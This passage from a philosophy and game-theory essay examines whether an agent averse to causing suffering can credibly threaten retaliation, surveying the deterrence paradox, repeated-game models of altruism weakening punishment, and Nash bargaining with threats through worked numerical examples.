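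Gauthier prefers his direction because he thinks rational agents should choose the disposition that serves them best and then act on it. MacIntosh reports a reply by the philosopher Mark Vorobej that being disposed to retaliate is best before an attack, but being disposed not to is better afterwards. By Gauthier's own standard the agent should then switch, and an adversary can foresee this. If the agent can't switch, the disposition resembles a doomsday machine inside its head, and it is doubtful that the agent chooses to retaliate at all.

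In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis argues that we can't infer whether retaliating is right from whether intending to retaliate is right, or vice versa. They are different acts, so forming the intention today can be right even if retaliating tomorrow would be wrong, but the right act may cause the wrong one. If deterrence really worked this way, the officers ready to fire would be both benefactors of their country and monsters, and Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on them.

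I find nothing in this separation that tells a good agent how to acquire the intention.

Lewis himself points out that an intention seems to combine beliefs and desires about one's own future acts. To implant an intention to retaliate, the agent would have to implant a desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then be rational only in a minimal sense, since it would satisfy that one desire and go against the rest. A suffering-averse agent that followed Lewis's advice would have to want, at least a little, to hurt someone.

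### Why promises survive and threats fail

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his defence of threats but not his defence of promises, which he calls assurances. He imagines two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help only if he believes the first farmer will help him in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and move to Florida, so once he has been helped, he would gain by not helping in return.

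Gauthier now thinks it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves the agent better off than making no commitment would have. The farmer's promise meets this condition because exchanging help is better for him than harvesting alone. He can therefore promise sincerely, even though breaking the promise would be better still for him.

In another example, the farmers share a lane and the neighbour proposes to stop helping to maintain it. The farmer threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If the neighbour stops anyway, the farmer can either maintain the lane alone or carry out his threat and have no usable lane. He prefers to maintain it alone, and would have done so if he had made no threat. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so it would be irrational. If he knows this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

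Gauthier objects to threats because they have to be carried out after they have failed, whereas promises have to be kept after they have worked. His objection is not simply that carrying out a threat harms the person who made it, since he would accept a similar harm in a puzzle of Kavka's. In the puzzle, a rich scholar pays someone a million dollars for sincerely intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness, and the person keeps the money whether or not they drink it. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink. Gauthier would drink, because being ill for a day with a million dollars is better than having neither the illness nor the money.

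A suffering minimizer's counter-threat fails this test. If a threatener causes 100 units of suffering and the minimizer retaliates by causing 50 more, the total is 150, which is worse than if the minimizer had never made the counter-threat.

Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm may be better off with a policy of retaliating whenever competitors cut their prices, even after paying for one round of retaliation. Suppose the minimizer faces ten such threateners. Without a policy of retaliation, it expects four of them to act, causing 400 units of suffering. With the policy, it expects one to act, causing 100 units, and its retaliation adds 50. The policy still reduces expected suffering from 400 units to 150, so Gauthier's rule would permit the retaliation.

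The rule would not permit retaliation that caused more than 300 units of suffering, because this would cancel everything the policy was expected to prevent. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the agent, and argues that no rational agent can sincerely make one. But a minimizer that judges each act by its consequences would not carry out even the 50-unit retaliation unless it expected this to prevent more suffering later, because retaliating would not change how much suffering the policy has already prevented.

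### Changing the aim first

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) objects that Gauthier's new rule protects agents from an unlikely disaster by exposing them to a much more likely one. He describes an agent whose only aim is to minimize harm to everyone and whose enemy can see its character. On Gauthier's rule, this agent cannot deter an attack because it is so averse to harm.

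MacIntosh also doubts that the rule saves promises. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's unchanged aims favour a new intention to leave for Florida. The farmer therefore has every reason to revert, and the neighbour can foresee this. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

His solution is for the harm-averse agent to change its aim before forming the intention to retaliate. It should replace the aim of minimizing all harm with the aim of minimizing all harm except what it would inflict in carrying out a deterrent threat. Adopting the new aim serves the old one because it makes an attack less likely. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating serves the new aim. The agent has no reason to return to the old aim, since reverting would make it less likely to do what it now wants.

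Kavka would call this self-corruption. MacIntosh thinks rationality requires it, and that a fully rational agent could do it without a hypnotist or a pill. People automatically come to want the means to their ends, and their beliefs change when they see new evidence. He thinks desires should likewise change when different desires would better serve the existing ones.

The comparison with belief is weak. Someone offered a million dollars to believe that the moon is hollow has a good reason to want the belief but no evidence for it, and will probably still think the moon is solid. Similarly, a minimizer could see that wanting revenge would be useful without coming to want it. Even if MacIntosh is right, the agent that deters is no longer a suffering minimizer, because it now makes an exception for retaliation.

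MacIntosh also argues that a theory with a fixed aim contradicts itself. Suppose an agent could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory requires this arrangement because it would reduce expected harm, but also rules it out because it would produce a forbidden intention. The contradiction follows only if forbidding an intention also forbids every act that would produce it. Lewis judges the acts separately, so he need not accept that. The argument also doesn't apply to a constraint-bound agent that has no overriding duty to reduce suffering, because nothing requires such an agent to arrange the brainwashing.

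The new aim is also narrower than ordinary vengefulness, because MacIntosh's agent would not retaliate if it learned that its threat could never have made the attack less likely. So an adversary who could prove that nothing would have deterred him would escape punishment, which gives adversaries a reason to make themselves impossible to deter.

Kroon thinks that a good and rational agent can form the intention to retaliate without corrupting itself, because it can get angry. When it imagines an attack, especially after all it has done to prevent one, it finds that it wants revenge and decides, within the imagined situation, to retaliate. It knows that this would be irrational, but both it and its opponents know that it might really react this way. Kroon concludes that deterrence depends on both sides seeing that even a rational agent's rationality is fragile.

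He admits that people often misjudge how they would react, especially when they imagine an attack on an ally rather than themselves. Whether a suffering-averse agent could deter in this way depends largely on its temperament. A person with strong scruples and a bad temper might. But an agent that gets no satisfaction from hurting others, like the player who never punishes in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, would imagine the attack and find no wish for revenge.

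### Retaliating only as far as is right

Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. The president in his argument can never be sure that retaliation is useless, and intends to retaliate only as far as it would be right. Kavka's fourth condition therefore doesn't hold, because nobody intends to do anything wrong.

Lewis says such a modest intention easily deters. Even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else, and the attacker would hate to lose those missiles just after angering an enemy. The attacker also "cannot know just what we do intend", or whether the defenders would do worse in anger than they had planned. Lewis adds that the American arsenal of the late 1940s was puny by later standards but, he supposes, still deterred Stalin.

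Kavka and Kenny object that a more dreadful intention must lie in the background. They suggest that a limited nuclear war stays limited because of the threat to answer an all-out attack with another, which would be pure revenge. Lewis replies that the victims could not recognize an all-out attack as such, so they would still be retaliating in the hope of doing some good. Kroon thinks Lewis is wrong about the history and that real states did intend massive retaliation, at least if all else failed.

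We can't tell from the absence of nuclear war which of them is right, because opponents may have feared something worse than the defenders intended. Lewis counts America's plans for massive attacks as part of its deterrent. He hopes nobody would ever follow them, but opponents can't tell that from the plans. If they could see an agent's values, the agent could not frighten them with plans it would never follow.

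Lewis can tolerate a lot of doubt about retaliation because nuclear weapons are so destructive. In the two-button example, a one-in-four chance that Bob would retaliate was enough to deter Alice. If his button destroyed $5,000 of her money instead of $2,000, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. But a suffering minimizer can't simply choose a bigger penalty, because it will not cause more suffering than it expects to prevent.

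It also needs something useful to hit. Suppose that after an attack the minimizer believes there is a chance s that the threatener will cause another 100 units of suffering, and that retaliation would stop him half the time. Retaliation that causes R units is worthwhile only if

s × ½ × 100 > R.

If R is 20, s must be above 0.4. If R is 50, not even certainty about further harm would justify retaliating.

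A threatener can influence both sides of this inequality. He can bring s close to zero by doing all his damage at once, or by proving that he cannot do more. He can also raise R by surrounding himself with people who would suffer in any retaliation. Lewis treats the closeness of missiles to civilians as one more thing for the attacker to fear. But it gives a minimizer a reason not to retaliate, and a ruler who cares little about his subjects may not fear it much.

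An opponent who can read a minimizer's values is no longer deterred by uncertainty about whether it would take pointless revenge. But he may still have to guess what its estimate of s will be after an attack, and it might conclude that retaliation would stop him. A transparent minimizer can therefore still deter some threats, mainly those from opponents who could go on to do further harm.

Dworkin considers a country that keeps its nuclear weapons but makes clear that it has not decided whether it would use them. He thinks this creates less risk of wrongdoing than intending to retaliate, but more than bluffing. This policy would suit a minimizer that doesn't yet know what would be best. It would not help a constraint-bound agent whose values are known, because no estimate of s would lead that agent to cause suffering. An opponent who could predict a minimizer's beliefs as well as its values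 could wait for an occasion when it would decide not to retaliate.

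## How concern for others weakens punishment in repeated dealings

Retaliation is more likely to be useful between parties who keep meeting, because an opponent who expects to deal with the same target again can usually harm it again. If Bob and Alice traded every month, for example, pressing his button after she robbed him might stop her from doing it again. Economists have long studied this kind of punishment, and several have asked what happens to it when the punisher cares about the offender.

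### How repetition makes punishment credible

The usual model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives an example in which two players each earn 6 in a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

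Now suppose they play indefinitely and each follows grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who cheats gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. Neither player gains by cheating if the discount factor is at least one half, meaning that a payoff keeps at least half its value when it comes one round later. The threat is credible without anger or a commitment device, because a player who expects the other to defect earns 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

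Folk theorems extend this to many other games. If players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Some of these arrangements use harsher punishments than an end to cooperation, and they work because anyone who refuses to punish becomes the next target. Carpenter, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Strong reciprocity and team production*, object that this requires coordination and very accurate information about what everyone has done. In theory, cooperation also fails if the players know which round will be the last, because they can reason backwards from it and conclude that nobody will ever cooperate.

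Punishing an offence may deter future ones by teaching the offender and any onlookers that the punisher is tougher than they thought. If they already know the punisher's values exactly, they learn nothing about its character, and the punisher has to rely on their expectations about what it will do next. They may still expect a victim who has tolerated an offence once to go on tolerating it, and a victim who has punished it to go on punishing.

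### A punishment that costs the offender 10

Suppose someone has cheated, and the victim can punish at a cost of 2 to itself. Punishing harms the offender by 10 and protects future gains worth 8 to the victim. Let *a* be the weight that the victim gives to the offender's welfare, so that 0 is indifference and 1 means caring about the offender as much as about itself. The victim punishes only if

8 > 2 + 10*a*,

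which means that *a* must be below 0.6. A victim with *a* = 0.5 compares 8 with 7 and punishes. A victim with *a* = 0.7 compares 8 with 9 and lets the matter drop. If the offender knows *a*, the threat doesn't weaken gradually as the victim becomes kinder. It is fully credible up to 0.6 and worthless beyond that.

The threshold falls to 0.3 if the future gains are worth only 5 because the relationship may soon end, or if the punishment harms the offender by 20. A punishment that harms the offender by 5 is credible even from a victim who cares about the offender as much as about itself, since the victim's future gains of 8 exceed its total loss of 7 from punishing. Altruists can therefore still credibly threaten mild punishments, but these may not deter anyone.

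### Altruists who can't be mean enough

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, challenged the view that altruism makes groups work better and helps families share resources well. They argued that other people can exploit altruists, who may then try to discourage further exploitation in ways that leave everyone worse off. Altruists also have trouble enforcing agreements, because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Alger and Weibull give an example of exploitation from Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in which people save too little for old age because they expect others to help them. Everyone would gain if those others could commit to not helping.

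Bernheim and Stark illustrated the enforcement problem with a repeated game, which Alger and Weibull restate. Two people each own a good and decide how much of it to keep and how much to give to the other. Each person's material payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount kept and the amount received. An altruist adds α times the other person's payoff, with the same α for both people. Equal sharing is best for the pair, but each would gain in the short run by keeping more. If either does, both play every later round as they would a single one.

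| | Selfish pair | Pair with α = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoff to each under equal sharing | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share each keeps after cooperation ends | 99% | 90% |
| Material payoff to each after cooperation ends | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Discount factor needed for equal sharing | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The selfish pair keep as much as the rules allow, so a breakdown costs them more than half of what they had. The slightly altruistic pair go on giving each other a tenth, which is enough to make the breakdown much less painful. They are also a little less tempted to cheat, but this doesn't make up for the weaker punishment, so they need more patience than the selfish pair to keep sharing equally. (Alger and Weibull describe the increase as 40%, although their formula gives about a third.)

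In the prisoner's dilemma, altruism at first makes cooperation easier to sustain. As α rises from 0 to ¼, the discount factor needed for cooperation falls from ½ to ⅓, because cheating becomes less attractive. Just above ¼, grim trigger stops working because a player who expects the other to defect prefers to cooperate, which gives 10α, rather than defect, which gives 2 + 2α. This player would rather earn nothing and let the other take 10 than have both earn 2. The players care enough about each other to cooperate without any threat only when α reaches ⅔.

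Alger and Weibull study only grim trigger, in which punishment never ends, so the punisher has no future cooperation to protect. A temporary punishment could still be credible, even from an altruist who could not credibly threaten a permanent one. With α = ½, a player values a round of mutual cooperation at 9, a round of mutual defection at 3 and a round of being exploited at 5. If defecting for one round would bring the other player back to cooperating, the punisher loses 2 in that round and gains 4 in every later one, compared with continuing to be exploited.

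### Why middling altruism can be the worst

*Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao 2008) examines when altruism weakens punishment more than it weakens the temptation to cheat. Two equally altruistic players give each other gifts in every round. A gift of size *g* raises the receiver's payoff by *g* and lowers the giver's by *c*(*g*), and each additional unit lowers it by more than the last. Each player gives weight 1 − α to their own payoff and α to the other's, with α between 0 and ½. At ½, they would want the same things. If either player gives less than agreed, both go back to the gifts they would make if the game had only one round.

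The result depends on how quickly the cost of a gift rises with its size, *g*. When the cost is *g*², more altruism always makes cooperation easier. When it is *g*⁴, small gifts cost so little that even weak altruists give generously without an agreement, so they lose little when the agreement ends. At α = 0.1, players whose cooperation has broken down still get 62% of the best payoff they could have had together, compared with 21% when the cost is *g*².

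With the steeper cost, selfish players need a discount factor of 0.25 to sustain the best gifts. At α = 0.2 they need about 0.37, and at α = 0.4 about 0.35. Cooperation is hardest at intermediate levels of altruism, where players are still somewhat tempted to cheat and the threat of punishment does little to deter them. Selfish players can punish each other effectively, and very altruistic players hardly want to cheat.

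Some evidence for this comes from outside economic models. Nakao cites Timothy Guinnane's study of credit cooperatives, which were very successful in rural Germany but failed when reformers tried to copy them in Ireland. Guinnane argued that borrowers who were close to one another could not convincingly threaten to penalize defaulters. A later study of group lending in Thailand also found lower repayment where borrowers were more altruistic toward one another. These cases are only suggestive, because close neighbours may differ from others in many other ways.

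Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, studies a larger society. On an imaginary island, people sit in adjoining gardens drinking beer. They finish their bottles one after another, and each person either walks to a bin or throws the bottle into someone else's garden. A thrown bottle harms the garden's owner by 1 unit and benefits the thrower by an amount that varies randomly between 0 and 1 and that everyone can see. Throwing therefore does more harm than good, so it is efficient for nobody ever to throw a bottle. The islanders can threaten that if someone does, everyone who later finishes a drink will throw the bottle into the offender's garden, and that anyone who refuses will be the next target.

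Povey assumes infinitely many players who move once each, live forever and discount the future at the same rate. They all give other people's welfare the same weight θ, between 0 and 1. Raising θ has three effects:

- The temptation effect: people are less inclined to harm others for their own benefit.
- The willingness effect: they are less willing to inflict punishment.
- The severity effect: punishment bothers them less. An altruist minds a fine less if the money goes to other people, and a complete altruist doesn't care whose garden a bottle lands in.

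When θ is exactly 1, nobody wants to throw a bottle and no punishment is necessary. But Povey proves that when θ is slightly below 1, the efficient outcome cannot be sustained however patient people are, because they are still slightly tempted to throw bottles and are so altruistic that they can hardly punish one another. If every saving between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the discount factor is ½, the islanders can keep their gardens clean for any θ up to 0.6 but not between 0.6 and 1. (The threshold in the earlier example was also 0.6, but this is a coincidence.) A θ of about 0.42 keeps the gardens clean for the widest range of discount factors.

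Povey argues that the losses from too much altruism are often more than negligible, but they are modest in this example. At θ = 0.8, the islanders miss the perfect outcome, but they throw a bottle only when it saves them more than 0.875. This happens one time in eight, and the harm is then only slightly larger than the benefit. Selfish people would throw every bottle if nobody punished them.

### When only one side cares

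In all these games the players are equally altruistic, so whoever is reluctant to punish is also reluctant to cheat. A suffering-averse target can't count on facing a threatener who is equally altruistic. If Alice is selfish and Bob is altruistic, altruism doesn't weaken her temptation to cheat. Punishment would also hurt her as much as it would hurt any selfish person, so the severity effect disappears too. Of Povey's three effects, only Bob's unwillingness to punish remains.

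In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both have an α above ⅔ cooperate without threats because neither wants to defect. But if Bob has such an α and Alice's is 0, she can defect in every round. He would rather keep cooperating than respond with permanent defection, so she earns 10 each round and he earns nothing. His outcome worsens as his α rises and doesn't recover even at the highest levels. He could still try punishing her temporarily if he expects that to change what she does.

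### What altruists do to free riders

Those models treat punishment as a means of protecting future payoffs. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, instead assume that people punish because they want offenders to be worse off. In their model, group members choose how much effort, between 0 and 1, to put into a project that benefits everyone equally. They then see what the others contributed and can give up some of their own payoff to punish them. They play only once, so nobody can punish to improve later behaviour.

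Each member gives another member's payoff the weight *a* + λ(2*e* − 1), where *a* is unconditional altruism, λ is the strength of reciprocity and *e* is what the other person contributed. Someone who contributes everything gets the weight *a* + λ, and someone who contributes nothing gets *a* − λ. When the weight is negative, the member is willing to pay to hurt that person. A contributor therefore escapes punishment by giving at least

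*e*₀ = ½ − *a*/(2λ).

More altruism lowers the minimum contribution needed to avoid punishment. Take λ = 0.5, and suppose that each unit of effort returns 0.3 to the person who makes it. With no altruism, everyone contributes the minimum, which is 0.5. At *a* = 0.2, the minimum falls to 0.3, and everyone contributes exactly that. Beyond that point, people start to contribute more than the minimum because they care about the others, but contributions don't return to 0.5 until *a* reaches about 0.67. Nobody punishes anyone in this range, so an observer would see only that altruistic people contribute less than people with no altruism.

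Hwang and Bowles cite laboratory evidence for the assumption that people punish for the sake of punishing. Armin Falk and colleagues ran a one-shot experiment, so punishment could not change later behaviour. Punishing also cost as much as it took from the target, so it could not narrow the gap between the two players' earnings. Still, 60% of those who had cooperated punished defectors. In a repeated game run by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, players punished low contributors even though no one learned how much others had punished them until the experiment ended.

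The evidence that altruists punish less comes from the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, who had American students play a public-goods game. In each round, students chose how much to contribute to a joint project, saw what each teammate had given, and could then pay to reduce a teammate's earnings. The researchers also measured how altruistic and how reciprocal each student was. According to Hwang and Bowles, students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. More reciprocal students punished more. Students punished free riders even in the final round, when selfish players would have had no reason to.

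Altruism affects punishment in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is small. An offender who knew only that a teammate was unusually altruistic would have had little reason to expect to go unpunished. The experiment also compared people who already differed in altruism, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Simon Gächter and Benedikt Herrmann found that Russian adults who contributed more to a public good punished low contributors less, after controlling for others' contributions and many personal characteristics. But people can contribute for reasons other than altruism.

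Altruism may also matter less where people can sustain cooperation without it. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand measured altruism by how much people gave when dividing a sum of money with someone else. Those who gave more also cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when selfish players could not have sustained cooperation, but not when they could.

Kamei and Tabero (2025) note in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* that letting people punish each other often fails to make groups better off when the targets can punish in return. In the earlier example, a victim that expected reprisals to raise the cost of punishing from 2 to 5 would punish only if *a* were below 0.3.

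### Offenders, bystanders and severe suffering

The word "altruism" covers care for the offender and care for everyone the offender might hurt next, and these have opposite effects on punishment. Suppose that punishing also protects bystanders from harm worth *B*, to which the victim gives weight *b*. It now punishes if

8 + *bB* > 2 + 10*a*.

An agent that cares about everybody as much as about itself has *a* = *b* = 1, and punishes if bystanders gain more than 4. An agent that cares only about the offender punishes only if *a* is below 0.6, as before. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that care for an offender's victims might make people more hostile to the offender and so cancel the effect they describe. They also note that altruists who punished to improve behaviour might punish more than selfish people. They think it implausible, on the evidence, that people calculate this way, but a suffering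 minimizer would.

Concern for offenders can even be a reason to punish them, if they gain from the cooperation that punishment restores. If that cooperation were worth 5 to the offender, the victim would compare 8 + 5*a* with 2 + 10*a* and punish at any *a* up to 1. Parents reason this way when they discipline a child for the child's own good. Alger and Weibull, however, use a loving parent as their example of someone who can't credibly threaten even a mild punishment.

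A suffering minimizer values its own future gains only if they would prevent suffering. It can more easily deter a threatener who is likely to be around for years, or whose success would encourage imitators, than one who is about to leave. A constraint-bound agent would refuse to cause suffering whatever the value of *B*.

Most of the results about altruism don't carry over to an agent that objects only to severe suffering. Players in Nakao's game and in Bernheim and Stark's punish by giving less, and those on Povey's island punish by littering. The agent doesn't mind others losing money or convenience, so its *a* is 0 for punishments like these, and it can threaten them as credibly as a selfish agent can. It has difficulty when ending cooperation would cause severe suffering, for example by cutting off food or medicine that the other side's population depends on, or when only severe suffering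 would deter the threatener. Its *a* may then be far above 1. If it counted each unit of the offender's severe suffering as five units of its own ordinary losses, it would be comparing 8 with 52.

### Kind people who punish

A common reply to the worry about altruists is that people can be kind in general and still be tough on those who behave badly. Carpenter and colleagues call people "strong reciprocators" if they are generous to strangers but will pay to punish a teammate who shirks. In Hwang and Bowles's formula, these people have positive *a* and λ, and they give a complete defector a weight of *a* − λ. In the earlier example, a victim with *a* = 0.7 would not punish. If the same victim also had λ = 0.2, it would give the offender a weight of only 0.5, and its threat would be credible again.

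Hwang and Bowles add that the more people value reciprocity, the wider the range over which additional altruism reduces contributions, because altruism then has more fear of punishment to remove. Greater reciprocity still raises contributions at any given level of altruism within that range. In the example with *a* = 0.2, doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 raises the contribution needed to avoid punishment from 0.3 to 0.4.

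They also suggest, without working it out in detail, that a group might do better if some members were altruistic and others reciprocal than if the same people were both. The altruists would contribute freely, and no concern for others would weaken the reciprocators' willingness to punish. But such a mixture may not last. In evolutionary models they describe, unconditional altruists do better than reciprocators because they enjoy the same cooperation without the burden of punishing anyone. The altruists gradually replace the reciprocators, and free riders then take over.

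How much reciprocity an agent needs in order to punish depends on whether punishment protects anything. In a single encounter, an agent has to give the offender's welfare a negative weight, which means wanting the offender to be worse off. In repeated dealings, it only has to care less about the offender. A victim that lowered the offender's weight from 0.7 to 0 would punish because 8 is more than 2, without enjoying the harm. A person who gives suffering some weight could do this and still be kind to everyone else, but a suffering minimizer could not, because it gives everyone's suffering the same weight, whatever they have done.

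## What the missing counter-threat costs in a bargain

An agent that can't threaten retaliation may still have something the threatener wants, such as trade or the use of a shared resource. The two sides will then probably bargain, and the agent may get worse terms because it can't threaten in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggested that people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion. Bargaining theory can quantify such losses.

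### Nash's two stages

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining took as given the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) let the parties influence it through threats. When a buyer and a seller can only walk away, their situation determines what each gets without a deal. If each could also burn down the other's shop, they would have to decide what to threaten before they discussed the price.

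In the first stage of Nash's model, each side commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. In the second, they bargain knowing both commitments, and if they don't agree, each must do what it threatened. The economist Eric van Damme explains in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) that the model depends on an umpire who enforces contracts and commitments. Nash wrote that the threatener must be "compelled to carry out his threat", since he generally wouldn't want to do so otherwise. In the model the parties always agree, so the threats affect only the terms of the agreement.

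The calculation is simple if payoffs are transferable, meaning that the parties can pay each other in a unit that is worth the same to both. They choose whatever produces the largest total, *s*, and share equally what they gain by agreeing. If disagreement would leave one party with *d*₁ and the other with *d*₂, the first gets

*d*₁ + ½(*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = ½*s* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Each side's share of the bargain is half the total plus half the difference between its own disagreement payoff and the other's. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games* that each side therefore chooses the threat that makes this difference as favourable to itself as possible. A threat that would lower both sides' disagreement payoffs by 5 gains nothing, because it leaves the difference unchanged.

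Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that several other theories of bargaining and arbitration give the same answer when payoffs are transferable. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, because they split each game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Adding the best result of the cooperative part to what each player can guarantee itself in the competitive part gives Nash's formula. Kalai and Kalai recommend the value to arbitrators and do not claim that it describes how people negotiate, so it is better treated as a measure of leverage than as a prediction.

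### A bargain over 100

Suppose an agreement yields 100 in total and each side gets 40 without one. If neither side can make threats, they split the gain of 20 and get 50 each.

Now suppose that one side is ruthless and can cause suffering that the averse side counts as a loss of 30, at a loss to itself of 5. If it commits to doing this when talks fail, disagreement would leave the averse side with 10 and the ruthless side with 35. The averse side's share falls to 50 + ½(10 − 35) = 37.5. Nobody suffers, but the averse side has lost 12.5 that it might have used to prevent suffering elsewhere, and it has less than the 40 it would have had if the two sides had never met.

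If the averse side can destroy 20 of the ruthless side's resources while losing 5 itself, without making anyone suffer, its share recovers to 45. If it can do the same damage only by causing suffering, which it counts as a further loss of 40, it would lose 45 by retaliating, and threatening to do so would lower its share to 25.

| What the sides commit to | Averse side without agreement | Ruthless side without agreement | Averse side's share | Ruthless side's share |
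|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| The ruthless side's threat alone | 10 | 35 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The same threat, answered by harmless destruction | 5 | 15 | 45 | 55 |
| The same threat, answered by causing suffering | −35 | 15 | 25 | 75 |

The counter-threat in the last row backfires even though it is binding and the ruthless side fully believes it. Carrying it out would hurt the averse side more than the ruthless side, so the averse side will accept worse terms to avoid a breakdown. In general, a counter-threat that would hurt the original threatener by *h* and the agent making it by *c* changes that agent's share by ½(*h* − *c*), so it helps only if *h* is greater than *c*.

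Kohlberg and Neyman compare this with an older method, based on Lloyd Shapley's work, that leaves out what a player would lose by carrying out her own threat. In one of their examples, a player can threaten to leave both sides with nothing, which gets her 3 out of a total of 6. When they change the game so that she could lose 1 by carrying out the threat, her share falls to 2.5, but the older method gives the same answer for both games. In the bargain over 100, the older method would give the averse side 45 even if it would lose 45 by using its only way to retaliate. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer to count this loss, which seems right for an agent that would hate to carry out its threat.

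### Taking threats off the list

One of Kalai and Kalai's axioms is that "Removing an action of a player cannot increase her value". Nash made a similar assumption. This holds for threats because each side can choose the threat that would secure the best difference for it if the other side responded in the most damaging way. Removing threats may eliminate the best one but can't add a better one.

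In the example, the averse side faces a difference of −25 if it threatens nothing, −10 if it threatens harmless destruction and −50 if it threatens to cause suffering. Losing the option of harmless destruction would leave it 7.5 worse off, which is half of the change from −10 to −25. It would not be worse off without the option of causing suffering, because it would never choose that threat.

A rule against causing suffering therefore leaves an agent worse off in a bargain only when it forbids a threat the agent would otherwise want to make. Suppose a constraint-bound agent counts the suffering it would cause as a loss of only 5. Retaliation would lower its own payoff by 10 in total and the ruthless side's by 20, so it gives up 5 by refusing to make the threat. A suffering minimizer that counts the same suffering as a loss of 40 gives up nothing by refusing.

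A third party that can threaten the ruthless side may not help the averse side. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the theory to several parties by taking each group a party could join, working out how far that group would come out ahead of everyone else, and averaging the results. Suppose a third party has no stake in the agreement and doesn't care about the averse side, but can destroy 20 of the ruthless side's resources while losing 5 of its own. Their formula gives the ruthless side 55, the third party 7.5 and the averse side the same 37.5 as before, so the third party keeps the whole benefit of its threat.

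### What caring more costs

If the averse side gave suffering twice as much weight, it would count the threatened harm as a loss of 60. Without a counter-threat, its share would fall to 50 + ½(−20 − 35) = 22.5. The next table gives its share at other weights, assuming it can retaliate only by causing suffering and gives the same weight to suffering caused by either side.

| Weight on suffering | Loss if the ruthless side acts | Own cost of retaliating | Threatens retaliation? | Share |
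|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Yes | 57.5 |
| ¼ | 7.5 | 15 | Yes | 51.25 |
| ½ | 15 | 25 | No | 45 |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | No | 37.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 85 | No | 22.5 |

An agent that doesn't mind suffering gets more than half, because it can threaten the ruthless side, which has nothing to threaten it with. An agent with a weight of 1 gets 20 less. In this example, most of that loss (12.5) arises because the agent minds suffering, which lets the ruthless side threaten it. The other 7.5 arises because its aversion leaves it with no worthwhile threat to make in return.

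A harmless counter-threat like the one described earlier would gain the averse side 7.5 at any weight above about 0.4. That is a large part of what it loses at a weight of 1, but a much smaller part at 2. To get back to 50 at a weight of 2, it would need a threat that hurt the ruthless side by 55 more than it hurt the averse side, and the ruthless side has only 40 to lose without an agreement. At a weight of 3.5, the averse side gets nothing without a counter-threat. Above that, it would have to give the ruthless side some of whatever else it owned. Nash's model therefore allows losses as large as Moorhouse and MacAskill feared, but an agent that cares this much about suffering would need far more than an ordinary counter-threat to prevent them.

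These weights make sense only if the averse side can express suffering in units of resources. An agent that gives suffering some weight can do this by asking how many resources it would give up to prevent the suffering. A suffering minimizer wants resources only to prevent suffering, so for it a loss of 30 means as much suffering as 30 units of resources could prevent. It has no separate weight on suffering to double, but if its resources became half as effective at preventing suffering, the same threat would count as a loss of 60 and its share would again be 22.5.

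Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) mentions that the formula also requires parties who can make binding agreements with side payments and who are indifferent to risk. The formula would not fit an agent that gave a small chance of terrible suffering more weight than its probability times its severity.

### If threats don't bind, or talks can fail

The ruthless side would lose 5 by carrying out its threat, so unless it were bound to do so, it would keep its 40 when talks failed, and the averse side could insist on 50. If only the ruthless side can bind itself, the averse side gets 37.5, even if it has a harmless way to retaliate. If both sides can bind themselves, the averse side gets 45. In Nash's model, every threat binds, so the result includes the effect of a counter-threat that the averse side may be unable to make credible, for the reasons given in earlier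 sections.

*Commitments to threat strategies in Nash bargaining* (1993) notes that committing to a threat is voluntary in principle, and adds that choice to the model. In the bargain over 100, each side would commit regardless of what the other did, since committing would gain the ruthless side 12.5 and an averse side with a harmless weapon 7.5. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for them than in Nash's single bargain. This makes Nash's assumption more plausible between neighbours or trading partners than between strangers.

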